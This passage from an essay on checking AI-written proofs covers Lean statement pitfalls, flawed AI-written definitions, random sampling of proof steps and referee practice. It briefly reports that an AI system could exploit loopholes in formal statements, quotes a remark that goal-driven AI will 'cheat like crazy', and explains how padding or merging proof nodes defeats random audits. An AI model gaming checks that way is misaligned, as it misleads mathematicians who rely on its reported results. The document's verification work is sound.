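    (hp : ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ p → d = p) : 24 ∣ p ^ 2 - 1 :=
  absurd (hp 1 (one_dvd p)) (by omega)
```

The hypothesis `hp` now requires every divisor of p to equal p. Since 1 divides every number, p must be 1, which contradicts 3 < p. No number satisfies both hypotheses, so the theorem is vacuous. The one-line proof only derives this contradiction, so it would work with any number in place of 24. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because anything follows from a contradiction.

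The other slip comes from Lean's conventions. In ordinary mathematics 1/0 has no value. Proof assistants find it inconvenient to work with functions that are undefined at some points, so Lean assigns a "junk value" there and sets 1/0 to 0. This makes the following theorem provable:

```lean
theorem reciprocal_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

In words, some real number has reciprocal zero. That is false in any algebra textbook, but in Lean the number 0 is an example.

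The same convention nearly spoiled Mathlib's first version of the Riemann Hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll recount that the statement excluded the trivial zeros but not the point s = 1, which the current version also excludes. Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed the omission after the announcement. Mathlib's function has a junk value at 1 that nobody chose. It results from the construction, which uses the formula Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s), where Λ₀ has an ordinary value everywhere, and then multiplies by π^(s/2)/Γ(s/2) to get ζ(s). At s = 1 the last term is 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0, and the multiplier is 1, so Mathlib's ζ(1) is Λ₀(1) − 1.

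If that number had been 0, the point 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. A long calculation showed that it is (γ − log 4π)/2, about −0.98, so the first version was harmless. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system could exploit such an oversight, and mathematicians might then believe it had settled a conjecture when it had settled a much easier question.

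### Which definitions to read

A reader can list the definitions behind a final statement by starting with its compiled form, in which Lean has replaced all notation with the names of definitions. The reader adds the definition of every name that does not come from a trusted library, then does the same for the names in those definitions, until only library names remain. Lean's `#print` command displays a definition, and a short program can collect them all. The final statement and the listed definitions make up the theorem's reading set.

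The reading set excludes proofs. But if a definition picks an object whose existence a lemma guarantees, the reader also needs that lemma's statement, since it specifies what the object is like. For the toy theorem as stated in the challenge file, the reading set is a single statement, because its names for primes, divisibility, powers and subtraction all come from Lean or Mathlib and lemmas B to F do not appear in it.

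The hypotheses need as much attention as the conclusion. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard describes how the company Logical Intelligence formalized a ChatGPT-generated paper in May 2026 that gave a counterexample to a question of Erdős. The formal theorem was conditional on a deep theorem of number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. A list of the axioms used in the proof would not show this gap, because the assumption is part of the statement. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used an AI model to remove the assumption, in a development of 1.2 million lines.

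The size of the reading set depends little on the length of the proof. Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes almost 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. But its final statement is short and anyone can read it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Comparator confirmed that this statement matches the one already in Mathlib.

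In July 2026 Buzzard also received a 1,076-line Lean file that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. In an ordinary group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity. The file contained a group scheme of order 4, an analogue of such a group in algebraic geometry, for which this fails. Buzzard had refused to read the 12-page informal version, but he reports on Xena that he needed less than five minutes to confirm that the Lean statement used only Mathlib's concepts, that it claimed a counterexample and that the proof compiled.

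Formal statements are much harder to check in fields without library definitions. Hartnett reports in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that Buzzard, Massot and Commelin had to combine more than 3,000 definitions of other objects to define perfectoid spaces in Lean. A reader who trusted no library would have to read all of them before starting on a theorem about perfectoid spaces.

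Buzzard's team has since written formal statements of 50 theorems that *Annals of Mathematics* published in the 2020s. Xena's *The Annals Challenge* estimates that this covers about 20% of the journal's papers since 2020. It calls getting anywhere near 100% a formidable challenge, because many of the other papers mention objects that Mathlib does not define. The benchmark catalogue in Lean's *Problems* avoids this difficulty by choosing problems whose statements mostly use existing definitions. These statements are easier to trust, but success on such a benchmark is little evidence of success in fields where people must write the definitions first.

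### Making the reading set smaller

Authors can reduce how much reading this check requires. Schmitt (2025), in *AI-discovered proof on psi-integrals (with Lean formalizat.)*, asked Lean users to look at code AI tools had written for him. GPT-5 had answered his question about certain numbers attached to spaces of curves. Each number depends on a list of whole numbers with a fixed sum and is largest when the entries are as equal as possible. The Lean code proves that a general class of functions behaves this way, and a separate proof on paper shows that Schmitt's numbers belong to the class.

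Schmitt thought of the formal part as about five definitions and one theorem. But another user, Eric Vergo, moved everything that needs no proof into a file called `Definitions.lean`, and the file held about 18 declarations. The Lean developer Kim Morrison asked for a prominent warning that nobody should trust the main result without reading and understanding that file. Morrison also proposed shortening the file by replacing a function that modifies a list, which needed several supporting lemmas, with a condition stating when one list is a modification of another. The condition needs far less supporting code.

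Checking definitions matters because small risks of error add up. If, for illustration, each definition independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 17% with 18 definitions and about 63% with 100.

Schmitt's case also shows how much a formal statement can leave out. Curves do not appear in the Lean theorem. The informal part takes about one page, and Schmitt expects that formalizing it could easily take years. He estimates that the formal part gave him about half the benefit of a complete formalization for about 0.01% of the work. That trade-off is good for a referee who knows which page still needs reading.

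Auditors can reasonably stop at library definitions that many people have reviewed and used to prove theorems. Buzzard wants Mathlib to become the canonical source for every definition in current use. James Hanson objected in Chow's discussion that Mathlib often departs from ordinary usage for technical reasons. His examples were the value of 1/0 and Mathlib's two separate notions of the dual of a Banach space, which analysts treat as one object with several topologies. His objection is about what words should mean in mathematics, but it also matters to auditors, who can stop at a Mathlib definition only if they know the library's conventions.

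A large new library does not deserve the same trust just because it compiles. In November 2026, Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had turned the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's chief executive, Carina Hong, wants definitions that do not "fight with each other". But consistent definitions can still be wrong, as in Guu's imagined library, where "IsPrime" is misnamed but no definitions would conflict.

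### Tests of a formal statement

Several tests can expose a bad statement before anyone reads all its definitions. The simplest is to try small cases. For p = 5, the toy theorem should imply that 24 divides 24. With the faulty hypothesis above, a user who tries p = 5 has to prove that every divisor of 5 equals 5, which is false because 1 also divides 5. Finding one object that satisfies all the hypotheses rules out an empty theorem.

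Another test is to try to prove the statement's negation. Buzzard reports on Xena that he had two AI systems write an exposition of some classical papers. He read it through and passed it to a company whose tool turns mathematics into Lean. The tool produced an explicit counterexample to one of the claims, because the exposition had described a standard construction wrongly. Buzzard had missed the error. A disproof is decisive, but a failed attempt shows little, because a false statement may be hard to refute.

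A third test is to derive known consequences of the intended statement from the formal one. Auditors did this for the Riemann Hypothesis with Robin's inequality. The table shows how well each of the three tests detects different faults in the toy theorem.

| Fault | Small cases | Proving the negation | Deriving known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number satisfies the hypotheses | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it, since the theorem never applies |
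| The statement covers all primes, including 2 and 3, so it is false | Finds it at p = 2 | Finds it | Misses it, since a false statement implies everything |
| The conclusion has 8 in place of 24, so it is too weak | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it, since divisibility by 24 does not follow directly |

In the last entry, divisibility by 24 is a theorem, so a prover could prove it from scratch. The test is informative only when the consequence is hard to prove without the statement under test, as Robin's inequality was.

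Two people can also formalize the same statement independently and then prove their versions equivalent. Loeffler and Stoll mention a form of the Riemann Hypothesis that Gomes and Kontorovich stated in Lean in 2020, which they could compare with their own in this way but had not tried to. It uses a different function, the Dirichlet eta function, whose series converges in the region that matters. A proof of equivalence would show that neither version has a mistake the other lacks, though both teams could still share a misunderstanding.

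The remaining test is to translate the formal statement back into prose and compare the result with the original. The translator should not see the original, and should work from the definitions rather than the names, because a name such as `IsPrime` suggests what the author meant. An AI translator may also write the sensible statement in place of the one in the code without flagging the change. The chatbot did this in the other direction, from prose to code, when Bastounis and colleagues gave it a faulty proof.

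### When lemmas need reading too

The reading set is enough for judging whether the final theorem is true. Even if an intermediate lemma has a misleading name or covers only a special case, the kernel checks that the final theorem follows from what the lemma actually states. But the intermediate nodes also need checking if someone claims that the formal proof follows a published argument, or offers those nodes for reuse.

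Buzzard writes on Xena that, as he understands it, the Fermat proof faithfully follows the early literature, specifically a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. The proof's main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. An earlier formalization covers the smaller odd primes, so the final theorem has no gap.

Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, compared selected intermediate statements with the papers and found differences in wording and scope. One concerns the proof's central idea, that certain elliptic curves are modular. The 1995 exposition defines a modular elliptic curve by several equivalent geometric properties, one of which is that a standard curve called X₀(N) maps onto it. The Lean definition requires a modular form, a highly symmetric function, whose coefficients agree with numbers computed from the elliptic curve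 at all but finitely many primes.

Getting from the Lean definition to the geometric one requires a further theorem, which Asher's audit did not find in the code. This does not affect Fermat's Last Theorem, because the proof needs only the coefficients. But a number theorist who wants to reuse the result to obtain a map from X₀(N) would have to supply that theorem. Another definition, for the modularity of a related object called a residual representation, applies only to the special curves that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce.

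None of the differences that Asher investigated established an error in the Lean code or the literature. One AI agent wrote a report comparing each selected passage with the code, and another challenged the report using the paper and the code. The second agent corrected some of the first agent's findings, which suggests that a single pass would have been unreliable. Asher fixes the version of the code and gives page numbers in the paper, so an expert can check each comparison in a few minutes. This helps because Claude's agents used roughly 29,500 theorems in the final proof, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. To test the claim that the proof follows the literature, readers can start with the few theorems that have counterparts in the papers.

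### Buzzard's objection to AI-written definitions

In December 2025 Buzzard wrote in Schmitt's discussion that he had always opposed trusting AI to formalize definitions. A wrong definition, unlike a wrong proof, usually compiles. He suggested an experiment in which people would define the problem that a moduli space of curves is supposed to solve, and AI would prove that a space solving it exists.

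Schmitt agreed that AI was not reliable enough to build extended theories unsupervised, and asked whether people could write the core definitions and statements and let AI fill in the gaps. Vergo's separate file for definitions serves the same purpose by putting everything the kernel can't check in one place for people to review.

A trial two months later supported Buzzard's caution. *AI Lean definitions* (Asher, 2026) opened a discussion of whether AI could define reductive groups, a class of groups given by polynomial equations that is central to the Langlands program in number theory. Roughly, such a group is reductive if it has no nontrivial connected normal subgroup consisting of unipotent elements. A matrix g is unipotent if some power of g − 1 is zero. As far as Buzzard could tell, Asher's first attempt, made with Claude, was wrong in characteristic p.

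Morrison then gave Claude a standard set of lecture notes and Buzzard's advice on how to approach the definition, but no mathematical corrections. Another AI system, Codex, reviewed the draft and found serious errors. Under Claude's definition only the identity was unipotent, so every group would have been reductive. The draft also made the points of every group commute, even for groups of invertible matrices. Testing the draft on 2 × 2 matrices would have revealed both errors, since these do not commute in general and the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) is unipotent but not the identity.

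Buzzard read Claude's revised draft. Its definition of a reductive group added no condition to that of an affine algebraic group. The definition of a semisimple group, a more restricted kind, contained the line `radical_trivial : True`, a condition that every group meets. The name describes the right requirement, and the definition is valid Lean. Claude's plan for further work was better, and Buzzard judged it coherent apart from some shortcuts that he would delete.

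These attempts concern one difficult definition and models from early 2026, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Asher's Fermat comparison can't be used for this either, because Asher selected the passages. To estimate how often AI-written statements are wrong, experts would have to check a random sample against the sources and separately record the errors that change a final theorem.

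The mathematician Matthew Ballard replied that nobody would get a useful definition from AI without supplying tests, and asked Buzzard which theorem would convince him. Buzzard named the classification of connected reductive groups over an algebraically closed field, which matches them with combinatorial objects called based root data. Proving this would be a huge project, so Ballard asked for simpler facts that lead up to it. Ballard also rejected the choice between people and AI, and wanted experts who understand the goal to manage the tools. Buzzard pointed out that such a person would need to know the Langlands program, Lean and AI, and not already work for a technology company. Chris Birkbeck suggested hiring two postdocs, one for the mathematics and one for Lean.

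By September 2026 Buzzard sounded more confident. After the Fermat proof, TechRadar quoted him as saying that AI formalizations were "robust enough to be built upon", since the proof has many layers. This is compatible with his earlier objection. The AI-written definitions in the Fermat proof do not appear in its final statement, so an error in one could waste the agents' time but not change what they proved. A theorem about reductive groups uses the definition of a reductive group in its statement, so an error in that definition would change the theorem. Buzzard is still adding fundamental objects from modern number theory to Mathlib, where other people review them.

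## What a random sample of steps can establish

Random sampling can estimate how often AI-written statements are wrong. It could also help with long proofs that no kernel has checked, such as the prose reconstructions of Alpöge's argument. An auditor who cannot read a whole proof can pick some of its nodes at random and check each one locally.

Suppose a proof has 400 nodes and the auditor has time to check 40. A node is faulty if it does not follow from the nodes it lists. Assume for now that the auditor notices every faulty node they check.

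### The chance of catching a fault

Let N be the number of nodes, n the number in the sample and k the number of faulty ones. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. There are C(N, n) possible samples, all equally likely. A sample misses every fault if all its nodes come from the N − k sound ones, which can happen in C(N − k, n) ways. The chance of catching at least one fault is therefore

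1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

If one of the proof's N = 400 steps is faulty, an auditor who checks a random sample of n = 40 steps has an n/N, or 10%, chance of catching the fault. If twelve steps are faulty, the first is outside the sample with probability 360/400. If it is, the second is outside with probability 359/399, and so on down to 349/389 for the twelfth. The product of these fractions, 0.277, is the probability that the sample misses all twelve, so the auditor catches at least one fault about 72% of the time.

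The auditor can also choose the confidence first and work out how many checks it takes. For one fault and 95% confidence, n/400 must be 0.95, so the answer is 380. For more faults, Aslam, Popa and Rivest give a formula simple enough for election officials with a hand-held calculator. To catch at least one of k faults with confidence c, round up

(N − (k − 1)/2) × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/k)).

With twelve faults and 95% confidence, this is 394.5 × 0.221, or about 87.2, so the auditor needs 88 checks.

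| Faulty nodes among 400 | Chance that 40 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 380 |
| 4 | 34% | 211 |
| 12 | 72% | 88 |
| 28 | 95% | 40 |

### Why a clean sample does not establish the theorem

Now suppose that all 40 sampled nodes pass. If the proof had 27 faulty nodes, a sample of 40 would include none of them 5.25% of the time; with 28, the figure would be 4.69%. The auditor can therefore exclude 28 or more faults at 95% confidence, but not 27, which would be an error rate of 6.75%.

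Establishing the theorem requires a much stronger guarantee, because a single faulty node can remove its support. By the composition principle, the clean sample shows only that the theorem holds if the other 360 nodes do. An election audit may only have to show that fewer than some number of precincts are wrong, since a few miscounted precincts cannot change the result if the margin is wide. But a proof check has to rule out even one fault, and the table shows that this takes nearly a full check.

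The 95% means that a proof with 28 or more faults would pass this procedure less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the theorem is true, or even that the proof has at most 27 faults. To get a probability for a particular proof, the auditor needs an estimate made before the check. Suppose they thought there was a 30% chance that the proof had exactly one fault and a 70% chance that it had none. After a clean sample, the chance of a fault is 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7), or about 28%, barely lower than before. If the 30% had been for twelve faults, the same sample would have reduced it to about 11%.

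### What the error rate is good for

A random sample of steps can expose careless work, but it is much less likely to find a single mistake in careful work.

An auditor can use random samples to compare sources of proofs. Suppose the auditor checks 40 nodes from each of two AI systems and finds no faults in the first sample and six in the second. If the systems had the same error rate, all six faults would land in the second sample only about 1.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the first system is more reliable on this kind of proof, but little evidence about whether any one of its theorems is true.

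Sampling can also save time on bad proofs. An auditor who checks nodes in random order can stop at the first fault and return the proof to its author. If k of the N nodes are faulty, this takes (N + 1)/(k + 1) checks on average. For 12 faults among 400 nodes, the average is 401/13, or about 31 checks. For 40 faults, it is about 10.

The estimate also helps someone decide whether to pay for a full check or a formalization. Two faults in a sample of 40 steps suggest about 20 in the whole proof, so it makes sense to ask the author to fix those before hiring experts. A sample with no faults makes the full check more worth paying for, but does not replace it.

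### Checkers that miss faults

Real checkers miss some of the faults they look at. Suppose a checker misses each faulty node it examines with probability m, independently of the others. If a sample contains j faulty nodes, the checker misses all of them with probability m^j. The chance of catching at least one fault is 1 minus the average of m^j over all possible samples. If the whole proof has only one faulty node, this chance is (1 − m) × n/N, where n is the number of nodes sampled and N is the total number of nodes.

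*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI systems find such errors. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labeling 1,860 steps in 200 AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems. GPT-5 flagged 78.7% of the incorrect steps and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 43.7%. The weakest checkers accepted nearly every step, and GPT-4.1 flagged only 14.1% of the incorrect ones.

Later tests have used harder proofs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite proofs as nodes, each with its premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary language, and then check every node separately. They tested this on 16 AI-written research proofs in which referees had found 24 errors. One run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% when the model read each proof as a whole.

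*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar rate for individual steps. The system cuts a proof into small units, quickly screens them all, then examines the suspicious ones more carefully, partly in Lean. In 50 proofs whose units were labelled by a human reviewer, the quick screening caught 174 of the 267 faulty units, or 65%.

Here is the 400-node example again, still with 40 checks, for a perfect checker and for catch rates of 79% and 66%.

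| Share of faulty nodes that the checker catches | Chance of catching a single fault | Chance of catching at least one of twelve | Faults not excluded by a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 72% | 27 |
| 79% | 7.9% | 63% | 35 |
| 66% | 6.6% | 56% | 42 |

The figure of 380 checks changes the most. A checker that catches 79% of faults has only a 79% chance of finding a single fault even if it reads all 400 nodes once, so no sample size can raise that chance to 95%.

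The rates in the table only roughly approximate the miss rate of a local check. Pandit and colleagues counted a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier error, even when its own inference was valid. A local check should accept such a step, because it takes the earlier one as given. When they asked for the first incorrect step, GPT-5 named it in 62.7% of the flawed solutions. That task is closer to finding the source of an error, but it is harder than judging a single step already chosen. An auditor can measure a checker's miss rate directly by adding nodes with known faults to the sample. Faults that arose naturally are preferable, since invented ones may be easier to spot.

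GPT-5 also raised false alarms, flagging 5.65% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify. At that rate, a sample of 40 sound nodes would produce about two false alarms on average, and would produce none only about 10% of the time. Someone therefore has to review the flags, and wrongly dismissing a flag on a real error adds to the miss rate.

A perfect score on a small test can also be misleading. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes an AI agent that must write out the details of each step and name every result it uses. The agent rejected all ten flawed research proofs in the test, while checking each proof as a whole caught eight. But an agent that misses 26% of flawed proofs would still reject all ten about 5% of the time. The agent also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs, in one case because the proof relied on a convention that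 specialists leave unstated.

Some errors are hard to assign to any step. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 112 invalid proofs. Most of the errors it missed were faulty reasoning or incomplete arguments, which the paper suggests is because checkers struggle to examine an argument as a whole. A good format can tie some of these errors to a specific step. For example, a missing case in ordinary prose may leave no step to mark as wrong, but in Lamport's format the QED step has to show that the cases cover everything. The missing case makes that step faulty, and a random sample can include it.

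### Why repeated checks help less than expected

When a checker is run twice, the second pass tends to miss the same faults as the first. If the misses were independent, two passes that each catch 79% of the faults they look at would together catch more than 95%.

Wang and colleagues asked one small model to judge each of 200 solutions up to 241 times and took the most common answer. That answer was correct, including the position of the first error, for 51.6% of solutions with one vote and 51.0% with 241. For 90 of the solutions, all 241 answers were the same. Pandit and colleagues also found that extra votes barely helped, but that letting a model reason for longer before answering did help.

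*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a more striking example. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review with much newer models missed a mistake in an earlier version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a statement about elliptic curves. If each round had independently caught such mistakes 66% of the time, all 12 would have missed it about twice in a million tries. We can't use this single case to estimate how common shared misses are, because people noticed it for being unusual. But it does show that an auditor should not multiply miss rates from repeated runs.

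Giving the model a different task seems to work better than repeating the same one. Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, found the mistake in the Manin paper. One part of it searches a proof at several levels of detail for possible errors, and another judges whether each one is real and serious. The same model is better at judging a specific objection than a whole solution.

Errors in research papers remain difficult to find even with these methods. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors later corrected errors in them. After eight runs, their method and the ordinary whole-paper check each missed roughly 40% of the known errors. These runs used a smaller model than the test with referees' reports did, so newer models may do better.

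### Deciding which proofs experts should read

A checker with a substantial miss rate can still save expert time when there are many candidate proofs and few good ones. Nie and colleagues calculate how many proofs an expert must read for each valid one that the checker lets through. If a fraction p of the proofs are valid, the checker rejects a fraction t of the invalid ones, and it wrongly rejects a fraction f of the valid ones, the number is

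1 + (1 − p)(1 − t) / (p(1 − f)).

On research-level proofs, with f (the share of valid proofs rejected) at no more than 5%, voting among repeated judgments rejected 35.9% of the invalid proofs and OSVerify rejected 58.0%. If only one proof in 20 were valid and f were exactly 5%, an expert would read 20 proofs for each valid one without a checker, about 14 after voting, and about 9 after OSVerify.

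These figures are for a weak model, which Nie and colleagues chose to imitate problems beyond a checker's ability. They also set the rejection threshold on the same proofs they used to measure the result, so the result could be somewhat worse on new proofs. Experts can use the filter to choose which proofs to read first, but they still have to judge whether each proof is right.

### What the format must guarantee

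The sampling formulas apply only if the author cannot change the proof in response to the draw. The author should publish the complete list of nodes first, and the auditor should then choose from it using random numbers that neither of them controls. If the auditor finds a fault and the author fixes it, the repaired proof needs a new sample. The auditor can't count the original sample as clean and claim the bound of 27.

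The list must also contain everything the proof uses. Suppose a node relies on a false fact that the author remembered but never stated. A strict checker will reject the node because the fact isn't on its list, but a generous one will supply the same false fact from memory and accept the node. The error then lies outside the 400 nodes, so the formula does not account for it.

Finally, the nodes should be similar in size, because an author can defeat a sample by hiding the difficulty in one large node. A perfect checker catches the proof with twelve faulty nodes 72% of the time. If the author merges those twelve into one long node called "main estimate", the mathematics is unchanged, but only one of the proof's 389 nodes is now faulty, and 40 checks hit it just 10.3% of the time.

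An author can get a similar result by padding the proof with trivial nodes. If the twelve faulty nodes stay separate but the author adds 3,600 trivial ones, a random sample of 40 from the resulting 4,000 will include a faulty node only about 11% of the time. A clean sample will still impress readers who don't check which nodes were in it.

Barkallah and colleagues recognize this weakness in their own format, since its basic definition lets someone put an entire complex proof in one node. They therefore ask for short nodes that use only a few others. Large nodes also raise the miss rate. When Wang and colleagues made their system check whole steps instead of small units, its share of exactly correct verdicts on olympiad proofs fell from 81% to 61%.

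A limit on length helps, but a short node can still be hard to check if its proof says only that the result clearly follows. Auditors need a rule for such nodes before they start, and the safest is to count a node as faulty if nobody can check it from what it lists. This rule gives authors a reason to split their hardest arguments. An auditor can also give important nodes a higher chance of selection, which requires different formulas, or let a referee or an opponent choose the steps.

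### Proofs designed for random checks

A few random checks are enough if the proof is written in a special encoding. By the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem from theoretical computer science, anyone with a complete formal proof can rewrite it so that a checker can test it by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is.

According to *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, a true claim has an encoded proof that the checker always accepts, while the checker accepts any supposed proof of a false claim with probability at most 1/2. Ten independent tests reduce that probability to less than one in a thousand. The encoded proof may be much longer than the original, but its length grows only as a fixed power of the original length.

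The encoding ensures that errors cannot be rare. *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2026) describes a version in which the claim becomes a long list of small conditions, each involving at most three yes-or-no values. The proof is a choice of all the values. If the claim is true, some choice satisfies every condition. If it is false, every choice violates at least a fixed fraction of the conditions, so a random selection of them will probably include a violated one.

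Suppose an encoding guaranteed that at least 10% of the nodes in any bad proof were faulty. Then 40 random checks would have at least a 98.8% chance of finding a fault in a bad 400-node proof. For a proof of a million nodes, the figure would still be about 98.5%, because the chance depends almost entirely on the fraction of faulty nodes.

One way to spread the errors is to encode the proof with polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If an author has to list such a polynomial's values at 1,009 points, using arithmetic modulo the prime 1,009, then changing one coefficient changes at least 999 of the values. The encoding turns the condition that every step is valid into an equation between polynomials. A single invalid step makes the two sides different, so they disagree at almost every point, and checking a random point will nearly always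 reveal the error.

The author could also submit a table of values that doesn't come from any such polynomial. The checker needs a separate test for this, which also reads only a few entries. A table with a handful of wrong entries may pass the test, but this does little harm because the other entries still determine the right polynomial. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (2026) uses a table of polynomial values and a test of this kind.

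The checker must choose positions at random here as well. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) explains that if the checker always read the same few positions, the proof would in effect consist of those positions alone. An author could make them look right and fill the rest with anything.

Structured proofs and blueprints do not spread errors in this way. If the reason for D in the toy proof contains a sign error, the other six nodes stay unchanged. This makes local checking possible, since each node has its own meaning and a reader can find and repair the one that fails. But a random sample can easily miss the error, because only one of the seven nodes contains it.

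The special encoding loses that readability. A reader who opens it at random finds a number in a table, not a lemma to understand or an idea to reuse. A failed test shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the faulty step in the original argument. The author must also start with a proof in which every inference is explicit. A kernel can already check such a proof in full, so mathematicians who have one gain little by encoding it for random checks.

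## Letting a referee or an opponent choose the steps

A random sample gives every step the same chance of being checked. Referees instead check the steps they think are most likely to be wrong, and if they guess well, a few checks can be as useful as hundreds of random ones. An opponent who wants the proof to fail has even more reason to search for its weakest step.

### How mathematicians choose what to check

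For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine tenured mathematicians at a US research university and combined their answers with Weber's earlier study of eight others. All nine read published proofs for ideas to use in their own research. Six sometimes read to find out whether a proof is correct, while two assume that a proof in a journal is probably correct. One of the nine does not always check every step, even as a referee. He first asks whether the theorem is likely to be true and what a proof would have to show. Then he looks for the main idea, and if it works, he expects the details to work too.

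Weber and Mejia-Ramos distinguish two ways of checking a proof. Readers can zoom in, going line by line and writing a small extra proof wherever a line looks doubtful, or zoom out, grouping the lines into a few methods and asking whether those methods could prove the theorem. All nine said that trying examples makes them more confident in a proof. In the earlier study, one mathematician accepted a doubtful step, and with it the whole proof, after trying a single example.

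Interviews are weak evidence of what people do. In a 2014 follow-up with the same main title, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, 92% of the 118 mathematicians surveyed agreed that they commonly skim a proof in a respected journal before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, looked for this habit by recording the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged six short proofs. Someone who skims first should reach the last line early. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time, and the students two thirds of the way through. One mathematician said afterwards that she would typically scan a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she had not.

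The mathematicians also moved between lines about 50% more often than the students. The extra movements were mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines, which suggests that the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason connecting one line to the next. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018), a later study using research-level papers, again found no evidence of skimming.

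Referees of long papers have to be selective. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, and collected more than 100 referee reports and other letters. He found that a paper often has only one referee, who typically does not read it line by line. Referees often know which "key places" to check in detail, and they also examine passages that look suspicious. They rarely find straightforward mistakes. More often they find gaps they can't follow, which the authors often manage to fill.

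Referees also consider who wrote the paper and whether the result is surprising. Greiffenhagen summarizes Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, who compared a paper's results with what they already knew and typically checked in detail only those that looked surprising or suspicious. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) quotes a mathematician who describes refereeing a 50-page paper by someone famous. The referee is short of time and unsure whether a doubt only reflects their own ignorance, so they tend to believe the paper.

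In an experiment that supports this account, Davies, Miller and Infante gave nine mathematicians six arguments and varied the supposed author (*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*). Most accepted an argument when they thought a colleague had written it, but were more critical of the same argument when they thought a student had.

### Why fluent AI prose weakens these cues

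These habits make sense when a person wrote the proof. Specialists know where such arguments usually go wrong, and awkward writing can be a sign of a weak step. Fluent AI prose removes the second cue. The author's reputation also helps less, because a system's record on other problems is weak evidence about a particular step. The main idea can also mislead a referee, since a well-known method looks equally plausible whether or not its hypotheses hold. Tao told Live Science that AI systems with a goal will "cheat like crazy" to achieve it. If so, the gap may be in a passage that looks routine.

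The First Proof project, which tests AI systems on research problems, shows how much checking this can require. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch basically right. A reader who trusted all ten answers would have accepted three or four bad ones. According to Harvard FAS, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, who conceived the project, said a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

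Trying examples and comparing claims with known results still work, because they test the mathematics rather than the writing. One of the six proofs in Inglis and Alcock's study contained the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. All the mathematicians rejected the proof, but only 55% of the students did. Trying 5 reveals no problem, but 9 disproves the claim because its only prime factor is 3. A structured proof makes such tests easier because it states every step exactly.

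### Whether two referees would agree

Choosing the right step is useful only if the referee can judge it. In the same study, five of the 12 mathematicians rejected one proof that earlier researchers had considered valid, and the 12 split six to six over another. One objection to the second proof was that it appealed to "the properties of e" without saying how it defined e.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians about a single proof from undergraduate calculus and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most people who accepted the proof still accepted it after hearing an objection, so they disagreed with the others not only because some readers had missed a mistake.

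Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 of them to judge five arguments. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a visual one, but agreement on the other three was above 98%. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an author may leave out. Leaf steps reduce this disagreement, because an author who has to cite a definition of e can't rely on readers to supply one.

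### Descending to one leaf

Greiffenhagen mentions that two referees spent a summer on Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and emailed him questions every day. In effect, they named a step and Wiles expanded it. An opponent can do the same under fixed rules. The author publishes the top-level steps, and the opponent names one that is false. The author then proves that step in lower-level steps, and the opponent names one of those. They continue until the opponent names a leaf, and the judge has to check only that step.

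Suppose the opponent challenges the false claim about remainders. Everything below is about remainders after division by 4.

```
5. Every n > 1 with remainder 1 has a prime factor with remainder 1.
   5.1  n is a product of odd primes.
   5.2  Every odd prime has remainder 1 or 3.
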